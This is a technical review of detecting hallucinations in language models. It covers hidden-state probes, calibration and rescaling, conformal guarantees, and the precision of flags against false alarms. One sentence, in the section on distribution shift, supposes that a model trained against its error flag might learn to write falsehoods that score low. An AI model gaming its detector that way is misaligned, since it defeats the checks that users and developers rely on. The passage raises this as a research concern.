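Another objection to probes is that signals that need less computation also detect errors. In the trivia test by Roy and colleagues, the probe for Qwen 2.5 7B had an AUC of 0.67, while the model's length-normalised probability had an AUC of 0.75. For Pythia 6.9B, an open research model, the figures were 0.66 and 0.76. The probe did better only for the two smallest models tested, by at most 0.03, and those models answered fewer than one in seven questions correctly.

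They also tried to use the probes to correct errors. If the weights identify a direction in the hidden states that correlates with hallucination, pushing the hidden state along it might turn a false answer into a true one. This never worked in any of the seven models, at any of the six strengths tested. The direction may correlate with errors without causing them, which would be enough for flagging an answer but not for correcting it.

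Roy and colleagues think the probe's real advantage is that it can be read before the model starts its answer. At that point its AUC was 0.63 for Qwen and 0.66 for the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia. This is a weak signal, and not quite the only one available that early, since the model has already computed the probabilities for its first token.

In *ICR Probe*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) also tested Qwen 2.5 7B on trivia but got the opposite result, with SAPLMA beating perplexity by 0.82 to 0.70. On Gemma 2, the two tied at 0.78. The weak result in the earlier test was therefore probably due more to the particular probe than to the hidden states. Roy and colleagues trained their probe on about 400 questions at a time and read only the first five positions of each answer. Six of their seven models were also base models, whose probabilities tend to be better calibrated.

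Better probes may extract more information. Zhang and colleagues built one that measures whether the change in hidden states from layer to layer comes from the earlier text or from knowledge stored in the model's weights, rather than reading the hidden states themselves. It beat SAPLMA in most of their tests, though not on Qwen's trivia answers. In *Beyond Token Probes*, Bar-Shalom, Frasca and colleagues (2025) treat the hidden states of all layers and tokens like an image and analyse them with a network modelled on those used for pictures. They report that it consistently outperforms probes that read one token in one layer.

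A developer who already has the text and the token probabilities needs to know how much the hidden states add. Most studies do not measure this. Han and colleagues (2025), for example, trained probes that need only a single long answer, for models of up to 405 billion parameters, and compared them with methods that sample repeatedly. Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, point out that such a comparison cannot show how much a probe still adds when several output signals are combined. They therefore combined every signal they could get without hidden states: the question, the answer's wording and format, the token probabilities, the agreement between samples and the model's stated confidence. Then they added a probe's score and measured the improvement.

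Li and colleagues did this for two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on two cybersecurity tasks. In one, the model had to recall the catalogue code of an attack technique or software weakness, and an answer counted as wrong if the code did not exist. Hidden states alone did very well, but adding them to the other signals raised the AUC by only 0.002 for Qwen and 0.004 for Llama. Little improvement was possible, because the code alone gave an AUC of 0.98 for Qwen. The same codes could appear in both the training and the test data, so a detector could learn which ones were fake. In the other task, a multiple-choice exam, the hidden states were weaker on their own but added more, 0.029 for Qwen and 0.060 for Llama. Llama's gain shrank to 0.039 when the baseline also included the full text of the response.

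For short answers, hidden states contain some extra information, but a developer with good output signals may not gain much from it. The gap is larger on long answers, where probes scored 0.87 and output signals 0.71 in the tests on Llama 3.3 70B. Some of that gap could come from training, because perplexity and entropy are fixed formulas while a probe learns from thousands of labelled examples. Two results suggest that training isn't the whole explanation. Hussain and Kantarcioglu trained a classifier on the pattern of token probabilities in each answer, and it reached 0.76 on HaluBench, well below the 0.91 of the best probes. Obeso and colleagues trained models to say whether their own sentences contained a hallucination, and the models did only marginally better than when they were asked without that training. Neither test included the full combination of signals that Li and colleagues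 used, so the exact gain on long answers remains unknown.

On long answers from open models, a trained probe is much more reliable than perplexity or entropy at ranking invented details above correct ones by risk of error, so Premise 1 holds for probes in this limited sense.

### The errors that probes miss

Many false statements claim a false relation between real things. Obeso and colleagues give the example of a phrase saying that someone was "elected to the National Academy of Sciences in 1946". The academy and the year are real, and the scientist may be too, but the election may have happened in another year or not at all. The researchers name such errors as the main limit of their method, because there is often no single name or number to mark as wrong.

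The training data covers these errors only partly. The labelling model was supposed to check whether each detail was correct in its sentence, so it could mark a real phone that belonged to someone else. When it could not pin the error on one detail, it sometimes marked a whole clause. But half of the marked passages were no longer than five tokens, and only about one in ten was longer than thirteen, so a probe is trained on many wrong dates and few wrong explanations. The method was also not designed to detect faulty reasoning or contradictions of a source document, though the mathematics result suggests that it catches some faulty reasoning.

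More labels might not be enough. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) distinguish hallucinations with no basis in what the model has learned from those that follow a strong but misleading association. For example, if a politician was born in Leeds but represented Manchester for thirty years, a model asked for her birthplace may answer "Manchester" because it has so often seen her name alongside that city's. They report that the model produces such an answer in much the same way as it recalls a true fact, so its hidden states mainly show whether it is recalling something, not whether the answer is true.

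Results on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, fit this account. Hussain and Kantarcioglu's best probe scored 0.75 there, compared with 0.69 for their wording baseline. They also measured how much the hidden states vary between ten answers. This measure scored 0.27, far below chance, because the states varied less for myths than for correct answers, so a flag based on it would have tended to mark the correct answers.

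A probe's score depends heavily on the mix of errors in the test. Obeso and colleagues used prompts that push a model to supply details it never learned, and probes catch those errors best. The chatbot errors Full Fact found were often real rules and figures attached to the wrong place or year, which a model may recall as readily as a true fact.

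## Whether a score keeps its meaning on new material

The mix of errors in a test affects both a probe's AUC and what its scores mean. Premise 2 holds if statements with a given score are wrong about as often in answers to customers' questions as they were in testing. This matters most for a product that shows a number, such as "80% likely to be wrong", but it also matters for one that only underlines statements, because the developer has to use test data to choose the score at which underlining starts.

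### Measuring calibration

As a formula, calibration means that for every score s,

P(wrong | score = s) = s.

A test set rarely contains many statements with exactly the same score, which is why the expected calibration error, or ECE, works with bins:

ECE = Σ (statements in the bin ÷ all statements) × |average score − share wrong|.

Here is the calculation for an invented detector and 1,000 statements, 100 of which are wrong.

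| Score | Statements | Average score | Share wrong | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.25 | 600 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.036 |
| 0.25 to 0.50 | 200 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.050 |
| 0.50 to 0.75 | 120 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.048 |
| 0.75 to 1 | 80 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.040 |

The contributions add up to 0.174, so the score is off by about 17 percentage points on average. The gap is much larger for the statements users would look at, since only 40% of those marked "90% likely to be wrong" would be wrong.

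### Good ranking, wrong percentages

A detector can have a perfect AUC and still give wrong percentages. If it scores every wrong statement 0.40 and every correct one 0.30, then all the statements labeled "40% likely to be wrong" are wrong, and none of those labeled "30%" are. Conversely, if 10% of all statements are wrong and a detector scores every statement 0.10, its ECE is 0, but its scores don't distinguish errors from correct statements.

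*HalluScan* (2026) compared hallucination detectors. The best-calibrated method had an expected calibration error of 0.083 after a correction to its scores, but ranked fourth of six by AUC. Another method mostly gave scores between 0.05 and 0.20, though 39% to 69% of the responses in that range were hallucinations.

Some ways of training a probe also produce scores that are not probabilities. With the ordinary logarithmic penalty, a probe does best by giving a score equal to the true share of errors. But Obeso and colleagues count each token inside a name, date or other checked detail ten times, because such tokens are far rarer than ordinary words. Imagine 100 tokens that look alike to the probe, of which 5 belong to false details, 5 to true details and 90 to neither. The true share of hallucinated tokens is 5%, but with the extra weight they count as 50 out of 190, so the best score is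 0.26. Later in training, only the highest score in each detail counts, which leaves the scores of single tokens without a clear meaning. A token shaded at 0.26 therefore can't be assumed to have a 26% chance of being false. The researchers' AUC figures do not depend on the scores being probabilities.

### Rescaling a score

A developer can often repair the percentages without retraining the detector. *Platt scaling* converts a score s into a new one with two adjustable numbers, a and b:

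z = ln(s ÷ (1 − s)), new score = sigmoid(a × z + b).

The developer chooses a and b to fit labelled statements left out of training. For the detector that scores errors at 0.40 and correct statements at 0.30, setting a to 10 and b to 6.3 would change those scores to 0.90 and 0.10.

*Temperature scaling* has one adjustable number, T, and computes sigmoid(z ÷ T). It makes scores more or less extreme but never moves one across 0.5, so it could not raise that detector's 0.40 to 0.90. *Isotonic regression* fits a step function that never decreases, which is more flexible but needs more labels. All three methods keep the order of the scores, apart from ties, so they cannot turn a poor detector into a good one.

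Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) tested two ways to recalibrate probe scores, Platt scaling and isotonic regression, in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*. They took 500 medical exam questions, paired each with a correct and a wrong answer, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrite the pairs in four styles. They trained linear probes on the textbook style for four open models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. The raw scores had an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.341. Platt scaling, fitted on about 100 labelled statements, lowered it to 0.135. Isotonic regression lowered it only to 0.234, probably because it also fitted the noise in such a small sample.

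An ECE under 0.05 is usually considered good, and only one of the 16 combinations of model and style achieved that after Platt scaling. However, each test set had only about 100 statements. With so few statements spread over ten bins, even a perfectly calibrated score would have an ECE of roughly 0.1 by chance, so Platt scaling may have worked better than it appears.

### What changes between the test and the product

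Rescaling assumes that the labelled statements resemble the ones customers will see. But the topic, language, answer length, system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), retrieved documents and model version may all differ. The model may even have been rewarded in training for avoiding the flag.

A change of topic alone does little harm to a probe's ranking. When Mishra and colleagues trained probes on some medical specialties and tested them on others, the AUC fell by only 0.03. A change of writing style lowered it by about 0.10. Abbreviated clinical notes were the hardest style, and training on all four styles recovered more than half of the loss. But the AUC fell by 0.12 on a second set of medical exam questions and by 0.21 on a third, where the probes scored between 0.52 and 0.60. Rewriting questions from the third exam in the style of the first made no difference.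 The researchers suspect the cause is how the examiners wrote the wrong answers. If so, the probes had partly learned patterns specific to one exam's wrong answers, and these may not appear in a product, where the errors come from a model.

The best thresholds changed even more than the rankings did. For one of the models, the best threshold ranged from 0.04 to 1.00 depending on the writing style, so one that worked on textbook prose could be useless on a patient's question. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that probes carried over reasonably well to new datasets in the same field, especially mathematics, but not consistently from one field to another, such as from factual knowledge to mathematics.

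Token probabilities need no training data, but their link to error also varies with the task. For Llama 3.1 8B, Obeso and colleagues measured an AUC for perplexity of 0.90 on trivia and 0.65 on long medical answers. In *Pinocchio*, Hayes, Pal and colleagues (2026) found that the same model's mean log-probability had an AUC of only 0.41 on seven hard benchmarks combined, where the model answered about a fifth of the questions correctly. The benchmarks differ greatly in format and difficulty, which may have lowered the combined figure, but a product that handles both trivia and difficult reasoning has the same problem.

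Probes trained on short answers also do worse on long ones. For answers based on retrieved documents, the best evidence comes from *Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, 2026), which tested probes on observer models. Probes trained on 15,090 responses with their source documents beat probes trained on far more answers to questions without documents, by 0.16–0.24 AUC. The two groups also differed in other ways, and a more closely matched comparison reduced the gap to 0.08–0.21. For a company whose product answers from its own documents, a modest set of labeled examples in the same format is therefore more useful than a large set of trivia questions.

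A new model version is a bigger problem for a probe, because the numbers in two models' hidden states do not generally correspond, so the old weights lose their meaning. Performance can drop even when the model stays the same. When Rathmayr and colleagues accidentally loaded an observer model at a different numerical precision from the one used in training, the AUC fell by 0.02 to 0.16.

There is little evidence on the remaining shifts. Both of these probe studies used only English text and kept the wording around each question fixed, so they don't show how another language or a new system prompt would affect the scores. They also left the models unchanged. Training a model against its flag could be the most damaging change, because the model might learn to write falsehoods that score low instead of writing fewer falsehoods. The joint training by Obeso and colleagues did not test this, because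 it rewarded hidden states that made errors easier to detect.

### Prepared errors and the model's own errors

Another shift occurs when researchers train a probe on prepared false sentences and then apply it to sentences the model writes itself. In *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, Lee, Seo and Lim (2026) report that simple probes work well on prepared text but that their performance collapses on the model's own sentences.

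In their main experiment, three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters read prepared factual and hallucinated texts from three datasets, one about common misconceptions and two made of dialogues. The researchers recorded the hidden state at the last token of each text. These hidden states form two overlapping clouds of points, one for the factual texts and one for the hallucinated texts. If μ₀ and μ₁ are the centres of the two clouds, the *mean shift* is the direction from one to the other:

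δ = μ₁ − μ₀.

A text's position along δ alone gave an AUC of 0.834. Removing this direction from the hidden states lowered the AUC to 0.499, no better than guessing. A linear probe that used the full hidden state, with a penalty on large weights, reached 0.952.

Most of the gap between 0.834 and 0.952 has a statistical explanation. If two bell-shaped clouds have the same shape and differ only in position, the best boundary between them is flat, and the best weights for a linear probe are

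w = Σ⁻¹δ,

where Σ describes how the numbers in the hidden state vary together. A hidden state in these models has about 4,000 numbers, which makes Σ hard to estimate. A method designed to stabilise this estimate reached 0.920 and so closed 73% of the gap. A small neural network, which can draw curved boundaries, did no better than the linear probe on average, and none of twelve more elaborate designs beat it. Simple linear probes suffice here because the two clouds differ mainly in position, so a more complicated boundary has little to add.

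Part of this success may still come from how people or models wrote the false texts. Lee and colleagues ruled out length as an explanation, but one of their datasets is the dialogue part of HaluEval. Hussain and Kantarcioglu could identify hallucinated answers in HaluEval from the wording alone.

The collapse occurred in a small pilot with one model, Qwen 2.5 7B, and 817 examples from TruthfulQA (447 factual, 370 hallucinated). On prepared texts, the best linear probe had an AUC of 0.943. When the researchers applied the mean-shift direction from those texts to hidden states from text the model had generated itself, the AUC was 0.477, which is indistinguishable from guessing in a sample of this size. The direction that separated the model's own true and false answers was almost at right angles to the one from the prepared texts.

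A plausible reason is that reading a falsehood differs from producing one. A prepared false sentence may contain words the model gives a low probability, whereas a false sentence the model writes itself consists of words it gave a high enough probability to generate.

The fall from 0.943 to 0.477 overstates the effect of changing the text, because the scoring method changed too. A full linear probe scored 0.943 on prepared text, and the single direction δ scored 0.477 on generated text. On prepared TruthfulQA texts, δ alone scored 0.815 for the base version of the same model. The simpler scoring method would account for about 0.13 of the drop, and the change from prepared to generated text for the other 0.34.

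The pilot gives developers of a live product reason not to rely on a probe trained only on prepared errors, because it could look excellent in testing and be worthless in use. The pilot does not show that hidden states lack information about a model's own errors, since the linear probes of Obeso and colleagues, trained on model-generated text, ranked errors well on long answers. It also does not show how a probe trained on real customer answers about tax would perform on answers about housing.

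Lee and colleagues also tested how much a probe recovers with new labels, by moving probes for Mistral 7B between their three datasets and adapting each with 500 labelled examples from the new one. The adapted probes had an average AUC of 0.703, compared with 0.931 for probes trained fully on the new dataset, so they had less than half the advantage over guessing. The test measured ranking, not whether a score of 0.8 means an 80% probability, although the paper calls the result rapid recalibration. It used only prepared texts, not text the model had generated itself.

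The paper attributes the poor transfer to different kinds of hallucination. The mean-shift directions of different datasets had an average similarity of only 0.12, on a scale where 1 means the same direction, while two halves of TruthfulQA with different question categories had a similarity of 0.85. The second result agrees with the small effect of topic in the medical tests. However, the false answers in both halves were written in the same way, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the kind of error from the effect of how the dataset was built.

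### How far new labels help

Rescaling a score on old material does not calibrate it for new material. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) used probes to teach reasoning models to state their confidence, and tested changes to the values and the ranking of the training labels separately. Changing only the values halved the expected calibration error (ECE) on familiar subjects, from 0.096 to 0.047, but left it at about 0.23 on unfamiliar ones. Changing only the ranking lowered the ECE on unfamiliar subjects to 0.145. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of models for satellite images, temperature scaling fitted on clear images left the ECE on heavily clouded ones almost unchanged, at 0.403 compared with 0.400 before.

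Labels from the new material can help a great deal if the score still ranks cases well. *Have I Seen Enough?* (2026) tested a probe that estimates whether a model has seen enough of a video to answer a question. On an outside benchmark, the probe's expected calibration error (ECE) rose from between 0.10 and 0.14 to 0.81. Its decisions were right only 14% of the time at the old threshold, but 87% of the time at a threshold chosen for the new benchmark. The probe had kept much of its ability to tell when the model had seen enough, but its scores had shifted.

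About 100 new labels may be enough for a useful correction. Hayes and colleagues trained a separate model to read a question and its answer and estimate the probability that the answer is correct. Platt scaling works on any score, including this one, which is not an internal signal. When they kept whole subject areas out of training, the ECE on those areas was 0.271, and fitting Platt scaling on about 100 labels cut it to 0.050. For answers from four models left out of training, the same number of labels cut the ECE from 0.259 to 0.076. Rescaling did not restore the ranking ability lost on unfamiliar subjects, so the researchers recommend further training to recover it.

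A single correction for all traffic can also hide large errors. Suppose 1,000 statements have a score of 0.20. Half are about employment law, and 5% of those are wrong. The other half are about benefits, and 35% of those are wrong. Overall, 20% are wrong, so the expected calibration error is 0, but the score is 15 percentage points too high for employment law and 15 points too low for benefits. *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) addresses this by fitting a separate Platt correction for each cluster of similar cases, so each cluster needs its own labels.

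### Guarantees from conformal methods

*Conformal prediction* offers a guaranteed error rate without assuming that the model's probabilities are right. For a multiple-choice question and a target of 90%, it works as follows:

1. Collect labelled questions, say 99, and compute 1 minus the probability the model gave to each correct option.
2. Sort the 99 results and take the 90th smallest as the cut-off. With n questions, the position is 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up.
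3. For a new question, keep every option for which 1 minus its probability does not exceed the cut-off.

The options kept will include the correct one at least 90% of the time on average. If the cut-off is 0.85, a product keeps every option with a probability of at least 0.15. For the phone in the Riley case, with "Black" at 0.67, "Samsung" at 0.24 and "Nokia" at 0.09, the product would keep "Black" and "Samsung", one of which is correct. A developer can set a flag's threshold in a similar way, so that a chosen share of errors score above it.

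The guarantee requires the labelled questions and the new ones to be *exchangeable*, meaning that shuffling them together would make no statistical difference. The developer can break this by changing how the model is run, even if the questions stay the same. For example, at a temperature of 0.5, "Samsung" drops from 0.24 to 0.12, so the old cut-off excludes the correct answer.

Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) measured this effect in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, testing eight small models on a difficult multiple-choice exam. They varied the temperature and the *quantization*, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory. With a target of 90%, the kept options included the correct answer 90.2% of the time when the settings matched. When the cut-off came from other settings, they included it 63.9% of the time on average and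 50.8% in the worst case. The effect varied in size between models and datasets, and some mismatches raised the rate above the target. Using the most cautious cut-off from all the expected settings restores the guarantee, but the product must then keep more options.

Changes in the questions also weaken the guarantee. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives more weight to labelled questions that resemble the new one and reports more reliable coverage on an exam spanning many subjects. This can work well only if the labelled set contains similar questions. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) tests the idea on hallucination detection with different mixes of subjects. The standard method came close to its target recall on average, but its recall varied more across mixes than the adapted method's.

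Even without a shift, the guarantee holds only on average over all questions. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a single threshold can be too strict for some prompts and too lenient for others, and adjusts it to each prompt. Another safeguard is to set no threshold when the data can't support one. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) does this with probes that predict robot failures, but its guarantees also lack theoretical backing on tasks outside the labelled set.

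### What to measure before showing a percentage

A developer who wants to show users "80% likely to be wrong" needs correctness labels for outputs from the product's own traffic, collected with the same model version, numerical precision, temperature and system prompt that customers will get. The labels must also match what the product marks. If it underlines phrases, someone has to check individual phrases, because the share of answers that contain an error doesn't give the chance that a particular phrase is wrong.

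The number of labels a developer needs depends on how much sampling error is acceptable. If 80% of the statements in a score band are wrong, a random sample of 100 from that band will usually estimate the error rate to within 8 percentage points, and a sample of 400 to within 4. Labeling 100 statements in each of five bands takes 500 labels. Sampling each band separately saves work because high scores are often rare. In the invented table, only 8% of statements fall in the top band, so a random sample of all statements would need about 1,250 labels to include 100 from that band. The developer also has to use separate labels for fitting a correction and for testing it.

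If a specialist needs five minutes to check a legal detail, 500 labels take about 42 hours, and separate checks of 500 labels each for four areas of law take about 167. The developer needs to repeat the check after a new model version or a substantial change to the system prompt. Between checks, the developer can monitor the distribution of scores without labels, but a sudden rise in high scores could mean either more errors or a shift in the detector. User complaints are a poor substitute for labels because they mostly concern errors that people noticed and provide little information about false statements with low scores.

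A language model with web search can label far more cheaply than a specialist, but its mistakes distort percentages much more than rankings. At the recall and false positive rate that Obeso and colleagues measured for their labelling model,

measured share wrong = 0.806 × true share + 0.158 × (1 − true share).

A band in which 2% of the details are false would appear to have 17% false, and one with 80% false would appear to have 68%. The developer can correct these figures by reversing the formula, but must first measure the labelling model's error rates on the product's own text, which again requires people to check a sample.

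An underline without a number needs less evidence. The developer has to know how often statements above and below the threshold are wrong. For each area the product covers, about 100 labeled statements on each side would give a rough estimate.

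## How many false alarms a flag produces, and how many users accept

Readers will keep checking underlined statements only if enough of them turn out to be wrong. That share is the flag's precision. It depends on the detector's recall r, its false positive rate f, and the base rate b, which is the share of statements that are wrong before anyone applies a detector. Errors with a flag make up r × b of all statements, and correct statements with a flag make up f × (1 − b), so

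precision = (r × b) ÷ (r × b + f × (1 − b)).

A developer can measure r and f on a test set full of errors, but has to take b from the product's own answers.

### Fewer errors, weaker flags

On long answers, the best probes of Obeso and colleagues achieved roughly 70% recall at a 10% false positive rate. If an answer contains 40 named details, such as people, dates and amounts, and 4 of them are invented, a detector with those rates flags on average 2.8 of the invented details and 3.6 of the 36 correct ones. The table repeats the calculation for answers with fewer or more invented details.

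| Invented details out of 40 | Right flags | False flags | All flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.0 | 3.0 | 10.0 | 70% |
| 4 | 2.8 | 3.6 | 6.4 | 44% |
| 1 | 0.7 | 3.9 | 4.6 | 15% |
| 0 | 0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 0% |

Flags from the same detector are therefore less likely to be right as the model improves. There are fewer errors to catch, and the number of false flags rises slightly because there are more correct details to flag by mistake. Even an answer with no errors would have a 98.5% chance of at least one flag (1 − 0.9⁴⁰), assuming the detector's mistakes are independent.

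The formula is easier to use with odds:

odds that a flag is right = (r ÷ f) × odds that a statement is wrong.

Recall divided by the false-alarm rate (r ÷ f) is 7 here, so at least half of the flags are correct only if at least one in eight details is wrong. The ratio may also get worse as models improve. If the remaining errors are mostly ones the model states confidently, recall will fall too.

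In *A Multi-Pass Large Language Model Framework*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) had language models look for errors in 1,000 consecutive radiology reports from a hospital database. With a single prompt, the model flagged 192 reports, and the doctors who reviewed them confirmed an error in only 12, or 6%. The researchers note that earlier studies planted errors in the reports, which can greatly overstate precision. Doctors wrote these reports, and the checker read only the text, but the same formula applies to any detector. For the observer-model probes of Rathmayr and colleagues, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell to about 0.40 on text from models that erred in about one response in ten.

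An AI checker can have high precision when errors are common, even if it misses many of them. *To Err Is Human* (2025) describes a checker that reported 316 possible mistakes in 60 published AI papers. Researchers confirmed 263 of them (83%), an average of more than four per paper. In a separate test, the checker found only 60% of 90 planted mistakes.

### Raising the threshold

A higher threshold removes false flags faster than right ones. How much faster depends on the distribution of scores, which can be approximated by two bell curves of equal width, one for correct details and one for invented ones. If the curves are far enough apart to give 70% recall at a 10% false positive rate, the AUC is 0.90, the same as for the best probe on Llama 3.3 70B. Moving the threshold then has these effects:

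| False positive rate | Recall | Precision, 4 of 40 invented | Precision, 1 of 40 invented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 70% | 44% | 15% |
| 5% | 56% | 56% | 22% |
| 1% | 30% | 77% | 44% |

When one detail in 40 is invented, the strictest of these thresholds brings precision back to 44%. The user would see about two flags for every three answers, which is easier to tolerate than four or five per answer. But the detector misses 70% of the errors at that threshold, so the absence of a flag would be little evidence that a detail is correct.

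Some researchers set the threshold much lower. *The Detectability Gap* (2026) describes a detector that is allowed to flag up to 30% of correct answers, and at that setting it catches 66% of wrong answers on a trivia test. If one answer in ten were wrong, only about 20% of its warnings would be right. The paper says that anyone using the 30% limit should first check it against the consequences of unnecessary warnings.

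### Checking the flags before showing them

A product can also test each flag with a second method and show only those that pass. Suppose an outside check keeps 90% of the correct flags and removes 80% of the false ones. For the answer with one invented detail, an average of 0.63 correct flags and 0.78 false ones remain, so precision rises from 15% to 45%. The product looks up fewer than five details on average instead of all 40, so an internal signal that takes little compute is useful for choosing which details to check.

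In a similar approach, Kim and colleagues stripped irrelevant material from the radiology reports, had a model list possible errors, and then had it re-examine each one in a separate step. The number of flagged reports fell from 192 to 88, while the number with a confirmed error rose from 12 to 14, a difference that could easily be due to chance. At $3 per human review, the cost of each confirmed error fell from about $49 to $19. Precision was still only 16%. Nobody reviewed the reports without flags, so the recall of both versions is unknown.

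*MAM-AI* (2026) describes a similar two-step check for a medical assistant that answers questions from nurses and midwives in Zanzibar. A specialised detector screened 2,989 answers, but its precision was only 36% to 57%, depending on the version of the assistant. It often flagged answers that were merely incomplete or that declined the question. GPT-5 then checked every flagged answer, and the researchers counted only contradictions and unsupported additions as hallucinations. They used the two-step check to measure the assistant's error rate. In a live chat, the second step would delay the warning.

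### Flagging only some claims

Another option is to flag only claims that matter, such as doses, deadlines and amounts of money. If 8 of the 40 details are like this and one in ten of them is wrong, the original detector raises 1.3 flags per answer instead of 6.4. Its precision is still 44%, because the filter removes correct and false flags in the same proportion. But users see fewer flags, and each correct one matters more to them.

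Someone or something must then decide which claims matter. In *To Err Is Human*, human reviewers considered 86 of the 263 confirmed mistakes substantive. The AI checker chose 76, but they agreed on only 62. A filter based on the checker's judgement would have hidden 24 mistakes that the reviewers thought important. Even a technically correct flag can waste a reader's time, since only 27% of the 316 reports concerned a substantive mistake.

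A developer can raise precision by not flagging the kinds of claim on which a detector is least reliable. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) examined the flags that AI reviewers raised on scientific papers without planted errors. For the strongest commercial models, a panel judged 30% of the flags about mathematics in astrophysics papers to be clearly false, and 67% of those in machine-learning papers, compared with 3% of flags about general issues. Flags about mathematics made up half of all the false flags. Dropping them would also remove the correct ones, and a reader may need to know about an error in a formula.

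A product could also show a short ranked list instead of marking everything above a threshold. In *U-Lens*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave 18 people long answers to check, with up to five checks per answer. When each sentence was labeled as having low, medium or high support, people used an average of 1.75 checks on text without an error. With a ranked list of doubtful passages, they used 0.13. The list also pointed to smaller pieces of text and explained what might be wrong with them, so the ranking may account for only part of the improvement. The study also left out nearly flawless answers, and on a flawless answer every item on such a list is a false alarm.

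### A threshold based on costs

The right threshold depends on what an error costs and what a needless warning costs. Let p be the probability that a statement is wrong, B the benefit of catching an error, and C the cost of a needless warning. The expected gain from a flag is

p × B − (1 − p) × C,

which is positive when

p > C ÷ (B + C).

In an experiment in *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026), one of the false chatbot answers gave the starting dose of labetalol, a blood-pressure drug, as 500 mg twice a day instead of 100 mg. If catching that error does 99 times as much good as a needless check does harm, the product should flag any dose with more than a 1% chance of being wrong. For a casual question, such as which year a song came out, catching an error may do only as much good as a needless check does harm, which would put the threshold at 50%.

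When 4 details in 40 are wrong, the detector from the first table is badly suited to both the dose and the year of the song. A flagged detail has a 44% chance of being wrong, and an unflagged one has a 3.6% chance. Both chances are above the 1% threshold for doses, so the product should warn about every dose, whether or not the detector flags it. A link to an official dosing guide beside each dose would be more useful. Both chances are also below the 50% threshold for the year of the song, so the product should not flag the year at all.

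With a better model, the same flag becomes useful for doses. If 1 detail in 40 is wrong, a flagged detail has a 15% chance of being wrong, compared with 0.8% for an unflagged one. The flag separates doses worth checking from doses that are safe enough by this standard, even though 85% of flags are false alarms. Low precision alone is therefore no reason to reject a warning when errors are serious and checking is easy.

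In practice, B and C are hard to estimate. B applies only if the user acts on the warning. C includes the time spent checking and the harm when a user rejects a correct statement because of a flag. The rule also requires a calibrated p for the kind of claim being flagged, and it treats each flag in isolation. If every needless warning makes the user less likely to heed later ones, that loss belongs in C. If this loss adds 4 units to the 1 unit for checking a dose, the threshold rises from 1% to 5 ÷ 104, or about 5%.

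### What false alarms do to people in the laboratory

*Alarm fatigue* is the tendency to respond slowly to alarms, or to ignore them, after many false ones. Research on automated warnings distinguishes two responses. *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning* (Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler) defines *compliance* as acting when an alert appears and *reliance* as holding back as long as there is no alert. For text flags, compliance means checking flagged passages and reliance means accepting unflagged ones. In principle, false alarms should reduce only compliance, because they give users no reason to distrust unflagged passages.

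In *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) found that false alarms reduced both compliance and reliance. They had 32 students use a joystick to keep a drifting target centred while watching a gauge that took some mental arithmetic to read. The system failed in 40 of the 80 trials. One group had no aid, and another had a perfect one. A third group's aid announced all 40 failures but also gave 32 false alarms, so 56% of its alarms were right. The fourth group's aid gave no false alarms but missed 32 of the 40 failures.

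Students whose aid gave false alarms did worse than those with no aid. They took an average of 1.9 seconds to report a failure, compared with 0.8 seconds without an aid, and were less able to tell failures from normal readings. They also accepted about a third of the false alarms. Their aid never missed a failure, so they could have ignored the gauge whenever the aid was silent. Instead they kept watching the gauge, and their joystick control suffered. Students whose aid missed most failures detected failures about as well as those without an aid.

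The result is a bad sign for flags that are right only 44% of the time, but it applies only partly to text. Each group had just eight students, who had to divide their attention between two tasks from second to second and learned after every trial whether they had been right. A chatbot user can read at leisure and often never finds out whether a flag was false. Fatigue may therefore develop more slowly, but a false flag may do more harm because the user believes it.

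### Experience in hospitals and software teams

Doctors see many automated warnings about drug interactions, allergies and doses when they prescribe. In a 2006 review of 17 papers, Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts, which shows that professionals will dismiss most warnings even when a patient's safety is at stake. The dismissed alerts were not necessarily all false, because a doctor may know about an interaction and have good reason to accept it. Doctors also have to dismiss an alert to continue, whereas a reader can ignore a coloured word. And a doctor often knows enough to recognise a pointless alert, while someone asking a chatbot about an unfamiliar drug does not.

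Some makers of code-analysis tools, which warn programmers about likely bugs, have set explicit limits on false alarms. Like text flags, these warnings appear beside particular passages. *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (Caitlin Sadowski and colleagues, 2018) sets a limit of 10% on "effective false positives", which include any warning the developer chooses not to act on. Al Bessey and colleagues at Coverity, which sold such a tool, wrote in 2010 that they aimed for less than 20% false warnings, and that people ignored the tool when more than 30% were false. These percentages are shares of warnings, so they correspond to precision of 90%, 80% and 70%.

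The detector in the example could meet Google's limit only by missing most of the invented details. Under the bell-curve assumption, its recall at 90% precision would be about 12% when 4 details in 40 are invented, and about 2% when 1 in 40 is. These estimates depend on the extreme ends of the curves, where the assumption is least reliable, but recall would drop severely in any case.

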